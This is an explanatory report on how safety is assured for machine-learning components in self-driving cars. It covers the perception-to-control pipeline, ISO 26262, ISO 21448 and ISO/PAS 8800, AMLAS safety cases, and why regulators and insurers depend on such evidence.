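# Safety and Security Assurance for Machine Learning in Self-Driving Cars, and Why Regulators and Insurers Depend on It

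## Self-driving systems, their learned parts and the meaning of assurance

A self-driving car is a road vehicle that completes journeys without a human driving or supervising. The hardware and software that together do all the driving are called its automated driving system, or ADS. Machine learning has been part of automated driving from early on. In 1989, a research vehicle called ALVINN steered using a small neural network, with 29 units in its middle layer, that turned camera images and laser range readings directly into a steering direction (Kapse, *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, 2026). The networks in today's cars are far larger, and some of those cars carry paying passengers with nobody in the driver's seat.

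A learned component gets its behaviour from examples rather than from rules written by programmers. Engineers choose the form of a network and a measure of error, and an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers until its error on the examples is small. The resulting network may recognise pedestrians very well even though nobody wrote down what a pedestrian looks like, but an inspector who opens the file will find millions of numbers and no rule. Anyone assessing whether a car that relies on this network is safe therefore has to decide what would count as evidence.

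### From sensor to brake

Suppose a woman steps out between two parked vans, 30 metres ahead of a self-driving car travelling at 40 km/h. If the car doesn't slow down, it will reach her in 2.7 seconds. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical design as a chain of separate modules, starting with the sensors. Cameras record colour and texture. Lidar measures the distance to surrounding surfaces by timing laser pulses, and radar measures range and speed even in bad weather. None of this requires machine learning. The sensors produce pixel values, a cloud of points and radar echoes, but they don't yet identify a person. Meanwhile, the car computes its own position from sensor readings and a stored map.

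Self-driving systems usually use machine learning for detection. A neural network takes in the sensor data and outputs a box around a region, a label such as "pedestrian" and, usually, a score for how well the data fit the label. The developer sets a threshold, and the system ignores detections that score below it. If the threshold is high, the system may miss a woman half hidden by a van, and the car then fails to react to a real hazard. Lowering it can cause false alarms, in which the car brakes unnecessarily, for example because the system labeled a poster of a person as a pedestrian. Most perception subsystems rely on deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2022), a brief from the JRC, the European Commission's research service.

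Tracking joins detections from successive moments into one moving object with a position, a direction and a speed. Many trackers do this with statistical formulas that engineers write by hand, while others use trained networks. Prediction then forecasts where the woman will be over the next few seconds, such as further across the lane or back at the kerb. This step often uses learned models because nobody has a formula for a pedestrian's intentions.

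Planning uses those forecasts to select a path and a speed, such as braking hard while staying in lane. A planner may consist of written rules, a trained network, or a mixture. At Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, one learned part outputs both the forecasts for other road users and the driving actions, as a diagram in Tsui's *ML at Waymo* (2026) shows. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) also lists a check on correctness and safety that runs while the car drives. Control, the last step, converts the plan into brake pressure and steering angle, and in the modular design it is usually conventional software. These are only tendencies. Nebot and Berrio Perez note that any of the modules may mix learned and conventional methods, so the boundary between the two can fall within a module and differs from one company's car to another.

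Errors travel down this chain. If the detector misses the woman for half a second, the car covers another five and a half metres, and the tracker, the planner and the brakes can all work flawlessly on a picture of the street that leaves her out. Kapse gives the example of a misread traffic light, a small perception error that leads to a wrong path and perhaps a collision. The same review points out that reducing what the car sees to boxes and labels loses the rest of the scene, including things a human driver would use (that she is looking at her phone, for instance).

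The alternative to a modular design is an end-to-end system, a single model trained as a whole to turn sensor data into steering and acceleration. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe two stages of training. The model first learns to copy recorded human driving. Developers then refine it by reinforcement learning, which rewards outcomes such as wider safety margins. This second stage often uses rare and dangerous scenes generated in simulation. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, Tesla adopted this design in 2024, when version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software replaced the entire chain of modules with a single network and discarded thousands of lines of hand-written code. In such a car, every step between sensor and brake is learned, and there may be no intermediate output, such as "pedestrian, 30 metres", for an outsider to check.

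How much this separates the companies is disputed. Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads onboard software at Waymo, argued in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that competitors' reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks. Waymo's own design is also learned from perception through to driving actions. A survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), calls the term "end-to-end" overloaded and would judge such systems by whether their structure, training and evaluation support safe planning, regardless of how little structure they appear to have. For assessors too, that seems a better test than whether a system counts as end-to-end.

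### Who is watching, and on which roads

Driver assistance leaves a human responsible for the driving at every moment, while an ADS drives without human supervision. An onlooker cannot tell the two apart from how the car moves. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) can steer, brake and change lanes all the way to a destination, but it counts as assistance because the person in the driver's seat must watch the road and be ready to take over. UA.News reported in *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* (2026) that in October 2026 Tesla's customers still had to supervise the system, while the company ran taxis without supervision in zones it had chosen.

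Engineers often express the difference using the levels defined by SAE International, a standards body. Systems up to Level 2 assist a human driver. A Level 3 system drives the car, but a human must take over in certain situations. A Level 4 system, such as a driverless taxi, needs no human within stated conditions, and a Level 5 system needs none anywhere.

Those stated conditions make up the operational design domain (ODD), which covers the roads, weather, speeds and other circumstances for which the developer designed the system. Tesla's zones cover only parts of cities, and its taxis there keep mainly to low-speed routes. A developer can also narrow an ODD. In November 2026 Waymo took its cars off all US freeways after several traffic incidents, according to FOX 13 News' *Waymo expands driverless rides to teens in Tampa, other U.S. cities*, but continued freeway tests with trained staff.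 When a car meets conditions outside its ODD, or can't go on for some other reason, it should carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, usually a controlled stop. Any claim that an ADS is safe therefore applies only to a particular ODD, since the same software may be safe on a dry city street and dangerous on a freeway in fog.

### Safety and the ability to show it

Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence that others can check, that a system has a stated property such as safety. It is distinct from safety itself. If two operators run identical cars in identical cities, their fleets are equally safe. But if only one has kept test records, crash data and an account of how the software works, only that operator can give an outsider a reason to believe its cars are safe. Well-founded confidence is also sometimes wrong, so a system can have good assurance and still be unsafe. The JRC brief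 uses the word more narrowly, for making systems auditable and understandable to human supervisors. Understanding a system is one way to gain confidence in it, but a long and honest record of performance might be another, even for a network that nobody can interpret.

A hazard is a situation that can lead to harm, such as a car that does not brake for a person in its path. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. No road vehicle is free of risk, so laws and standards use the term "unreasonable risk" for the level of remaining risk that they treat as unacceptable. How safe is safe enough for an ADS is still unsettled, according to *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), from the ITF, an intergovernmental transport body with 69 member countries.

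A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. For example, part of a safety case might claim that the car stops in time for people who emerge from behind parked vehicles. The argument would be that the detector finds such people at a certain distance and the brakes stop the car within that distance, and the evidence would be test results for both. This structure helps a critic see what to question, such as whether the tests were done at night or included people carrying umbrellas.

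The woman between the vans can come to harm in several ways, which engineers assign to different disciplines. If a camera cable breaks and the car fails to brake, the cause is a fault. Protection against unreasonable risk from faults in electronics or software is called functional safety, the subject of the standard ISO 26262. If every part works as designed but the detector cannot pick her out in fog, the cause is a functional insufficiency, a limit of a system that has no fault, which ISO 21448 covers. If someone has tampered with the software or put up a printed pattern that misleads the detector, the problem falls under security, which is protection against deliberate attack. The JRC also distinguishes malfunctions in natural driving conditions from those that an adversary causes. The distinction matters for evidence because attackers look for weak spots, and a failure that ordinary traffic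 would hardly ever produce can become frequent once somebody knows how to trigger it.

### Approval, and the present scale of driverless service

Countries differ in when they ask for evidence. Under type approval, as in the European Union, an authority examines a vehicle type and approves it before sale. Under self-certification, as in the United States, the maker declares that the vehicle complies with the standards and is responsible for it afterwards. The ITF points out that vehicle rules have always existed alongside driving licences, which test the human. An ADS is both vehicle and driver, so it fits neither system. Nebot and Berrio Perez report that developers retrain a model and then send the new version to the fleet. Each new version may behave differently from the one the authority examined. The ITF also fears that learned software may rewrite itself in use and soon make a certificate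 out of date, but this does not fit well with the practice Nebot and Berrio Perez report. Countries that use either type approval or self-certification can now also draw on the 2026 UN rules for automated driving.

Waymo runs the largest driverless service in the United States at the end of 2026, with more than 500,000 paid rides a week across 15 markets, according to Infobae's *Waymo permitirá que adolescentes de 13 a 17 años viajen solos* (2026). It had roughly 4,000 cars in October, according to Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (2026). Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June, according to company figures cited in El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). Tesla's cars had driven far less, nearly 2 million unsupervised miles by the end of September in parts of six metropolitan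 areas, and UA.News adds that those in the San Francisco Bay Area still have a safety driver aboard. Tesla had more cars than Waymo on the Texas register of automated vehicles in November, 1,507 to 1,321, according to Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026), but registered cars are not necessarily carrying passengers.

China's largest operator is Baidu's Apollo Go. In its third-quarter results, Baidu (2026) reported a footprint of 30 cities and a total of more than 390 million autonomous kilometres by the end of October, with driverless operation in Shenzhen and Dubai and road tests in London. In November, *百度李彦宏：无人驾驶出租车安全记录大约是人类司机的 10 倍* (2026), on the Chinese news site IT之家, gave a somewhat lower total of 350 million kilometres, of which over 240 million were fully driverless. Pony.ai and WeRide, two smaller Chinese firms, are expanding in Europe. Global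 Times' *Chinese companies gear up to shape a global ecosystem* (2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate of about 7,000 commercial robotaxis worldwide in 2025.

### Is assurance a precondition?

Thousands of self-driving cars are on the road, although no accepted method yet proves that a learned component is safe enough to drive. This seems to conflict with the plausible claim that regulators and insurers cannot accept such cars without accepted methods of assurance, but whether it refutes the claim depends on what "cannot" means.

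The claim that regulators and insurers depend on assurance may be a legal one, meaning that statutes or regulations forbid an authority to approve a self-driving car, or an insurer to cover it, unless its maker supplies a specified kind of assurance. Reading the law can settle whether this is true, and the answer can differ between jurisdictions. If an authority must approve a car before sale, that approval is an obvious stage at which the law can demand a safety case, but there may be no such stage if the maker certifies its own product.

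The practical claim is that regulators and insurers might refuse to approve or insure a car without good evidence, even where no law obliges them to refuse, because an official fears blame for a death or an underwriter cannot price the risk. This claim and the legal one can each be true without the other. An insurer may insist on documents that no statute mentions, and an authority with a legal duty to assess safety may approve a car despite having no agreed way to assess it.

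The ITF comes close to making the normative claim when it argues that approval is hard to justify if safety is not guaranteed, whatever the other benefits. But it also concedes that nobody can exclude every risk in advance, so "guaranteed" has to mean something weaker than proof. An opponent can reply that delay also harms people if the cars are safer than human drivers. This reply has force, but somebody must first show that the cars are safer, which also requires evidence. The fact that the cars are already on the road cannot settle the dispute, since regulators may have allowed them too early.

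"Accepted" is also ambiguous. If it means that engineers generally agree a method is sufficient, the cars now in service are strong evidence against both the legal and the practical claim, at least where they run. If it means only that a particular authority or underwriter was willing to take the file, the claim is true almost by definition and tells us very little. The version worth testing lies between these, and testing it means finding out what evidence a regulator or insurer required, whether an outsider could check it, and whether a car without it would have been refused.

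## Why software safety standards do not fit learned components

Carmakers had a way of gaining confidence in software long before they put neural networks in cars. ISO 26262, first published in 2011, sets out this approach for electronics and software whose malfunction could hurt somebody. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, reduce it to the principle that if developers work with enough rigour, the remaining risk from software failure will be acceptable. An assessor looks at how the developers wrote and checked the program and infers that few dangerous mistakes can have survived, without anyone having to measure how often the finished program errs.

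### How ISO 26262 builds confidence

Engineers start by identifying hazards to people, before anyone writes code. For the car approaching the parked vans, one hazard is that a fault stops it braking for a person ahead. Engineers grade each hazard on three scales, which *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) sets out in full. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries that the victim may not survive). Exposure, from E1 to E4, grades how likely the car is to be in a situation where the failure matters. Controllability, from C0 to C3, grades how hard it would be for the driver or others to avert the harm.

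Together the grades give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the most demanding. The standard uses a lookup table, but when every grade is 1 or above, adding the three numbers gives the same result. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower is rated QM, for "quality management", and needs no special safety measures. A failure to brake for pedestrians in a city would plausibly score S3 and E4. With an attentive driver who can usually step in, controllability might be C2, which makes the level C. With nobody at the wheel, controllability is C3 and the level rises to D. Abbaspour and colleagues, who work at the chip maker Qualcomm, expect automation to raise the level of some systems for this reason.

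Engineers set a safety goal for each hazard and break that goal down into requirements, first for the system and then for its hardware and software. At the lowest level, a programmer writes a rule such as "if the gap is shorter than the stopping distance, brake fully". A reviewer can check that line against its requirement and trace the requirement back to the hazard. Testers then work up from single units of code to the whole vehicle. Engineers call this process the V model.

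Testers must also show how much of the code their tests exercised. Statement coverage counts the lines that ran, and branch coverage counts the outcomes reached at each "if". A stricter measure, MC/DC, requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Salay and Czarnecki count 83 software methods in the standard, which recommends them more or less strongly depending on the level. For example, it highly recommends independent redundant software only at level D.

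### Where a neural network breaks the chain

Salay and Czarnecki use the safety requirement "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" to show that nobody can write a complete specification for the task. An upright object with a head, a torso, two arms and two legs is almost certainly a pedestrian, but a man in a wheelchair doesn't fit that description. An object 8 feet tall or more is almost certainly not a pedestrian. A programmer who tried to code the description would also need definitions of "arm" and "leg", which are no easier to write.

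Engineers train a pedestrian detector on examples because they lack a complete definition of a pedestrian. A specification covers every possible input, but a training set is finite and may contain few dangerous cases, because such cases are rare on the road. ISO 26262 assumes that the safety requirements for each component are complete. Training examples do not meet that assumption, so engineers cannot fully trace a hazard to the code that should recognise a pedestrian.

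Changing the requirement removes part of the difficulty. Engineers can specify "detect obstacles within 10 metres" precisely, and conventional processing of lidar and radar signals can meet it. Salay and Czarnecki would require developers to program whatever they can fully specify and to use learning only for the rest. A car that stops for every obstacle also stops for the woman. But the planner still needs the learned detector to identify her as a person, because she may change direction in ways a rolling bin will not.

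The detector is harder to review because a single weight in a network means nothing on its own, whereas a reviewer can follow a braking rule line by line. Salay and Czarnecki estimated what share of the standard's methods would remain usable, counting highly recommended methods double. If a component has a full specification but humans can't interpret its workings, 26% of the verification methods, such as reviews and code analysis, remain usable, along with 97% of the testing methods. If humans can interpret it but it has no specification, the figures are 50% and 52%. A pedestrian detector has neither a full specification nor workings that humans can interpret. They give no figure for this case, but it can hardly do better than the lower figure for each type of method, so at most about a quarter of the verification methods and half of the testing methods would remain usable.

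Engineers can measure code coverage on a neural network, but they learn little about its behaviour from it. A typical network runs much the same multiplications and additions for every image, so one photograph of an empty road can execute nearly all of its code. Whether the network detects a pedestrian depends on its weights, which are data, and code coverage measures only which lines run. Researchers have proposed substitutes such as neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that a set of tests activates, but high neuron coverage would still not show that the network detects people in fog.

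Salay and Czarnecki read ISO 26262 as treating every software test failure as serious, whatever the integrity level, because a programmer can correct an error once the input that triggers it is known. The standard tolerates a very low failure rate in hardware because nobody can eliminate random breakdowns. A detector that misses a few people in ten thousand test images counts as software, but it is more like hardware in that developers cannot eliminate every failure.

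Correcting those misses can invalidate earlier safety evidence. An engineer who changes a braking rule reviews that function and whatever depends on it, and the rest of the evidence still applies. To correct a detector, the engineer adds examples and retrains it, which may change any of its weights. Salay and colleagues point out that training can produce a different network even from the same data, because the algorithm may settle on any of several good solutions. Two such networks can behave alike but differ greatly inside, so an analysis of the old network's structure doesn't apply to the new one. Developers can rerun their tests, but the new network may miss people the old one detected, and the tests will reveal this only if they happen to include such people.

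### How much of the standard still applies

In 2017 Salay and colleagues sorted the 34 techniques that ISO 26262 lists for individual units of software by whether they work for learned components. Some work unchanged, such as testing at boundary values or injecting faults, which in a neural network can mean breaking connections at random. Others need adapting, such as the walk-through, in which reviewers step through an implementation together. About 40% do not apply at all. The highly recommended techniques that work unchanged are mostly those for the lower integrity levels, where the risk is smaller.

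One of the inapplicable techniques bans using the same variable name twice, to help humans read code. A network has no variable names to confuse, so the 40% figure for inapplicable techniques does not measure how much safety is lost. Salay and colleagues suggested that the standard should state the purpose of each technique and let developers meet it by other means. For some purposes, such as letting a human understand the implementation, no mature substitute existed.

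The 2018 report judged the standard's software requirements one by one.

| Part of the software process | Salay and Czarnecki's verdict | What they proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Coding guidelines | Generally not applicable | Prefer models that humans can interpret |
| Safety requirements | Partly applicable | Specify behaviour as far as possible, and add requirements for the data |
| Fault tolerance | Applicable | Use versions suited to learned components |
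| Design principles for code | Not applicable | Research into equivalents |
| Unit testing | Generally applicable | Adapt some methods |
| Code coverage | Not directly applicable | Use other measures with the same purpose |
| Match between test and operating environments | Applicable | Give it more weight |
| Verification of the implementation | Generally applicable | Depends on making networks interpretable |

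They also drafted twelve new requirements, including one to check why a test passed, since a detector can give the right answer for the wrong reason. Partial specifications are perhaps their most useful idea. For example, "A pedestrian is less than 8 feet tall" applies to every image, even though it doesn't fully define a pedestrian. Developers can use it to check training data or to reject detections that violate it while the car is driving.

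Both assessments are limited because they rest on the judgement of a small group at one university and examine the 2011 edition of ISO 26262, whereas newer work such as *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026) refers to the 2018 edition. They also assume that a learned component sits inside a conventional design. But the main obstacles, missing specifications and unreadable weights, come from the networks rather than the wording of one edition. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026) still describes the V model as too inflexible for modern machine learning.

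### Hazards without a fault

ISO 26262 covers only hazards caused by malfunctions. ISO 21448, published in 2022, addresses those caused by functional insufficiencies and by foreseeable misuse, such as a driver trusting an assistance system too much.

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into four areas by whether the developer knows about them and whether the system's behaviour in them is hazardous. A pedestrian crossing an empty street at noon would normally be known and not hazardous. If tests show that the detector misses people in fog, that scenario is known and hazardous, and the developer can add a sensor, retrain the network or exclude fog from the ODD. Some scenarios that nobody has considered would be harmless, and the rest make up the unknown hazardous area. This area might include a person carrying a mattress, if the detector fails on that case and nobody has tested it.

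This last area is the hard one because it contains only scenarios that nobody has discovered yet, so developers cannot tell how many hazards remain. A month of testing without a new discovery may mean that few are left, or that the test cars keep repeating the same routes. Learned components make the search harder because they have no written rules from which an engineer could work out which cases they will mishandle. Salay and Czarnecki separate unknown cases that closely resemble known ones, such as a familiar street scene with snow added, from all other unknown cases. Developers can generate the similar cases automatically. For the others, the report suggests simulating rare events or having the car detect unfamiliar inputs and fall back on an emergency action, but it concedes that the way forward is less clear.

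ISO 21448 also treats rare hazards differently. Under ISO 26262, low exposure can reduce a hazard's rating to QM, which requires no special safety work. ISO 21448 calls for an assessment of the remaining risk for any hazard that could injure someone and is not generally controllable, however rare it is. Abbaspour and colleagues give the example of a driver assistance feature that allows hands-off driving on certain roads. If its perception software wrongly concludes that the car is on such a road, the driver may let go of the wheel at the wrong moment. Their ISO 26262 analysis rated this hazard QM because the driver remains responsible, while their ISO 21448 analysis found that it could cause severe injuries. They then assumed, for illustration, that the remaining risk was too high. The example therefore shows how a hazard can be rated QM under one standard and still pose too much risk under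 the other, but it does not measure how often this happens.

While ISO 21448 was still in draft, Salay and Czarnecki noted that it dealt with hazards and vehicle tests but had no counterpart to ISO 26262's detailed requirements for developing software. Developers who followed it would know to check whether a detector missed people in fog, but would get little guidance on how to build the detector. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, followed in 2024.

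### A golf cart that saw a bed

A golf cart studied by TIGARS, a British and Japanese research project, is a small example of both kinds of failure. The cart's speed control, described in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020), relied on a stereo camera, lidar and YOLO, an open-source neural network that detects objects in images. The researchers tested the cart on rollers in a laboratory and its control system in a simulator.

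In the laboratory, the team placed a panel printed with the back of a car in front of the cart. YOLO often labelled the entire panel "bed" and some of the surrounding equipment "fridge". It also frequently produced the label "car", but with a lower score. The researchers suspected that the blank white space around the printed car caused the errors, because YOLO had been trained on pictures with different surroundings. The cart also sometimes registered a stationary object at a safe distance as too close, and a single false signal made it brake to a complete stop. The lidar was supposed to detect obstacles in the camera's blind spot, but it missed one or got its distance wrong.

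The poor detection, unnecessary full stops and blind-spot failures did not show up in the simulator. The simulator's timing also varied from run to run, so if a test gave a new result after a software change, the team could not assume that the change was the cause.

The project also tried static analysis on YOLO, a conventional ISO 26262 method that examines code without running it. In the first part of the same report, Bloomfield and colleagues describe running a commercial tool, Polyspace Bug Finder, over YOLO's C and C++ code. It reported memory leaks, which can cause crashes or corrupt data, and possible divisions by zero in the training code. Many calls to release memory did not check that the release was valid, which could lead the program to load wrong but plausible weights. The code also broke mandatory rules of MISRA, a set of guidelines for writing C in critical systems. In a webcam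 demonstration, two processes could use the same stored image at once. If a car relied on that code, a corrupted image might make the detector miss an object or report one that wasn't there.

These are potential errors, and the researchers did not trace any of them to a wrong detection. Even so, a bug that can load the wrong weights matters a great deal in a car, and an ordinary method found it. The old standard is still useful for the conventional code around a network. But YOLO might well have still misclassified the panel as a bed with every such bug fixed. *Disruptive innovations and disruptive assurance* (Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues, 2019), an earlier article on the project, concluded that compliance with standards was not enough by itself to make the assurance case for such vehicles, and that developers should also gather direct evidence of how the system behaves.

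### When one network replaces the modules

The learned components discussed so far are parts of a modular car, in which the detector passes its output to the tracker. At that interface, engineers can require the detector to report a person at a given distance and within a given time, and they can test this without the rest of the car. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that fixed interfaces allow engineers to secure each part separately, as long as each part meets its specification. The specification for a pedestrian detector will be incomplete, but the interface at least lets engineers apply the requirements they do have.

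Interfaces also let developers split a demanding requirement between components. Under ISO 26262, two sufficiently independent components, each developed to level B, can together satisfy a level D requirement. An end-to-end network has no such components, so the developer would have to add a separate one alongside it to split the requirement.

Salay and colleagues argued in 2017 that an end-to-end system no longer has the "units" on which much of ISO 26262 depends. Something that works like a lane detector may form inside the network during training, but a slightly different training set can change that structure arbitrarily. They also cited evidence that end-to-end training can in some cases need exponentially more data. They recommended that the standard allow learning only within components.

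Some developers have chosen end-to-end systems over modular ones. Kapse considers the work of building and maintaining connections between modules a significant drawback of modular systems. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads AI at Tesla, has said that the modular approach was much easier to debug but that writing human values into code proved very hard, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. The British developer Wayve argues in the same article that its single network adapts more easily to new cities. These arguments concern performance, but a system can drive better and still be harder to assess. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* finds that public evidence for end-to-end systems still consists mostly of benchmark results, with few formal guarantees.

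Recent research tries to attach requirements elsewhere. *UniSTPA* (2025) analyses an end-to-end driving system for hazards at every stage of its life, including training. One of its examples is a model optimised so heavily for fast cruising that it merges unsafely from ramps. Preventing this hazard means setting a requirement on how developers train the network, which an assessor could check without understanding the weights. But the monitors that the study proposes also exchange data with separate perception and planning modules, so the method may suit a single undivided network less well. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), from the University of Warwick, organises the evidence for an end-to-end car by phase of development, from setting requirements to monitoring after deployment. The university's *Driving AI with the first quantifiable safety framework*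 (2025) announced a framework, produced with Wayve, for testing the datasets behind such systems. Assessors can inspect data and procedures in any design, but it is uncertain whether good data and careful procedures lead to safe driving. That inference was easier to make under ISO 26262 when people wrote the code.

Waymo keeps some of the interfaces. Its model trains end to end and passes learned numerical representations between its parts, but it also produces explicit objects and road features that other software can check (Waymo, 2025). Waymo (2026) adds that a separate onboard system validates every path the driving software proposes, and calls this layer "non-negotiable" for driverless operation at scale. The explicit outputs and the validation layer give an assessor something definite to examine. However, the validating system is itself AI-based, so the questions about specification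 and review apply to it too, although its task may be narrower. Waymo also competes with the companies whose designs it criticises as black boxes.

Wayve responds to the black-box objection by saying that its network produces a safety map of the traffic around the car and identifies safe paths through it, according to a news report carried by Euronext. The map helps only to the extent that the network uses it to drive, since a network could produce an accurate map and still steer by something else. Salay and Czarnecki distinguish explanations that reflect a model's actual reasoning from justifications that merely sound right to a human, and accept only the former as a basis for assurance. An assessor could test whether the network relies on the map by altering the map inside the system and seeing whether the car changes course.

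## Building a safety case for a learned component

If an assessor alters the map inside Wayve's network and the car changes course, that shows the network uses the map. Developers still have to explain why this makes the car safe, which they do in a safety case. The safety case matters more for learned components than for ordinary software, because learned components lack the complete specification and readable code that safety arguments used to rely on for much of their support.

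A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the detector reports pedestrians within half a second". Evidence is a test result, an analysis or a record, and the argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Engineers usually draw a safety case as a tree. In Claims-Argument-Evidence notation, the boxes are labelled with those three terms. The widely used Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) has goals, strategies and solutions instead, plus boxes for context and assumptions.

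### An argument about one pedestrian

A developer might put this claim at the top of a small tree of claims: "On dry city streets, at up to 40 km/h, the car stops in time for a person who steps out 30 metres ahead." Two smaller claims support it. The first is that the detector reports the person within half a second, while the car travels 5.6 metres, and the second is that the brakes then stop the car within another 12 metres. The argument linking them to the top claim is that these distances add up to 17.6 metres, which is less than the 30 available. Several thousand recorded clips of people stepping into the road could be the evidence for the detector claim, and test-track measurements the evidence for the braking claim. A critic could object that the tracker and the planner take time too, and the developer would then have to add a claim about them.

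The argument can fail even if every number in it is correct. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023), from the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems, distinguishes confidence in the context, in the evidence and in the inference. The context could be incomplete because the developer's description of the streets leaves out people on scooters. The evidence could be flawed because the clips carry wrong labels or all come from the same few streets. The inference could fail because the detector reports 99.9% of people in time, but most of those it misses are stepping out from behind vans. The good average would then be weak evidence that it will report the woman in the example in time. The article describes separate arguments that developers can attach at these points to justify their confidence. Some researchers have tried to calculate one confidence score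 for a whole case, but this requires reliable scores for the parts, which are also matters of judgement.

Top-level claims often include the words "acceptably safe", and somebody has to decide what "acceptably" means. Abbaspour and colleagues list several principles that developers can use under ISO 21448. One is that the new system should be at least as good overall as what it replaces. Another is that its benefits should outweigh any new risks. A third, which sounds stricter, is that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. Developers then use the chosen principle to set a measurable target for each class of driving situation. A reader who disagrees with the principle can reject the safety case even if they accept all the test results.

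### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, tries to specify which claims developers need to make about a neural network, which a notation alone does not do. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into six stages and follows an imaginary stop-sign detector through all of them. Developers fill in a GSN template at the end of each stage, and the templates together form the safety case.

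**Scoping** starts with the car rather than the network. Engineers describe the vehicle, its surroundings and the detector's job, then derive safety requirements that do not mention machine learning. This addresses the concern that a team may perfect a component without asking how it could hurt anyone. For stop signs, Paterson and colleagues start from the number of signs a careful driver might miss per 1,000 miles, the number the car will encounter, and the number of camera frames that will show each one. Their detector must find a sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres, report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position. At ten frames a second, a false-alarm rate just under 1% could produce a false detection about every ten seconds, so these figures make sense only if the car waits until a sign appears in several frames before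 responding.

Next, the developers set **requirements** for the model that a test can measure. A model could score well and still leave the car unsafe. In the example, the model must reach a mean average precision of 0.90, even in rain, fog and glare or when signs are damaged or half hidden. This score combines misses, false alarms and the accuracy of the boxes. Because it replaces three separate limits, the developers must show that a model that reaches 0.90 also respects all three. They can ask experts to review how the limits were translated into the score, or simulate a car whose detector performs exactly as required and see how it drives.

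Data take the place of a specification, so the developers write requirements for the examples as well as collecting them. The examples must be relevant to the ODD, accurately labelled, balanced between classes, and complete enough to cover the listed conditions. A sceptic can then check, for example, whether the training data include wet evenings. The images for the stop-sign detector come from Germany, so the team has to remove signs that do not exist on British roads. It also adds synthetic images because too few real ones show heavy rain. The team must keep a separate verification set away from the people who train the model.

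Training usually produces many candidate networks. The developers must hand over the one they chose, its internal test results and a log explaining each development decision, such as starting from a network trained for an autonomous truck. The log provides evidence that they didn't choose the network by luck or for convenience. If several candidates meet every requirement, somebody still has to decide whether to prefer fewer misses or fewer false alarms.

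**Verification** checks whether the network has learned the task rather than just the developers' tests. People who did not build the model run it on the verification set and must produce results for each requirement. This set should overrepresent difficult but realistic cases, such as fog combined with low light. Mathematical proof can support the tests for some properties, but Paterson and colleagues say current methods do not scale to many networks used in industry.

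The last stage is **deployment**. A model that passed on a workstation may behave differently in a car. The stop-sign detector has to run on a smaller software library that stores its weights less precisely, so the team repeats the verification on the car's own hardware. The team must also list the assumptions the safety case depends on and plan how to detect when they stop holding. Some of this monitoring runs while the car drives and checks whether the detector meets its requirements. People do the rest more slowly, reviewing whether the requirements themselves still make sense.

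AMLAS does not specify how much evidence is enough. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled how to define precise metrics, justify the data requirements on safety grounds, or keep the evidence valid through the system's life. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* adds that the evidence is laborious to produce and that developers have few tools for producing it. The Fraunhofer article reports a continuing debate over whether anyone can make a convincing case at all for camera-based obstacle detection. It does cite a convincing case for a simpler learned function, but there the researchers could establish important properties of the environment and the model with high certainty, which is much harder in city traffic.

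### ISO/PAS 8800 and its neighbours

The car industry's own guidance on learned components is ISO/PAS 8800, which ISO published in December 2024. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard but must convert into one or withdraw within six years.

*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) explains how ISO/PAS 8800 fits with the older standards. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI system as a whole and the trained model inside it. ISO 26262 still covers the complete vehicle function and all conventional software, including a program that resizes images before the network receives them. ISO 21448 also applies when a function depends on complex sensors such as cameras or lidar. If a detector misses people in fog because its training set contained hardly any foggy scenes, developers would look to ISO/PAS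 8800 for how they should have specified and checked that set.

The document also adds a lifecycle for AI. System engineers pass safety requirements down to the AI developers, who pass them back if the network cannot meet them, for example because suitable data are hard to find or the network generalises poorly to new conditions. The system engineers can then narrow the operating conditions, add a different kind of sensor or build in redundancy. Developers also set requirements for the data, test properties such as robustness to disturbed inputs, and trace errors to the requirements, the data set or the model's design. After release they monitor the system, because training data cover only the conditions in which they were collected.

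Skoglund and colleagues applied this division to a network that estimates the charge in a car battery. A simple conventional monitor watches voltage and temperature and can block the network's output before the battery overheats. Much of the responsibility for safety therefore rests with the monitor, which engineers know how to assess. This works only to the extent that the monitor can catch the network's failures. A pedestrian detector is harder to monitor because no similarly simple measurement reveals that the network has missed a person.

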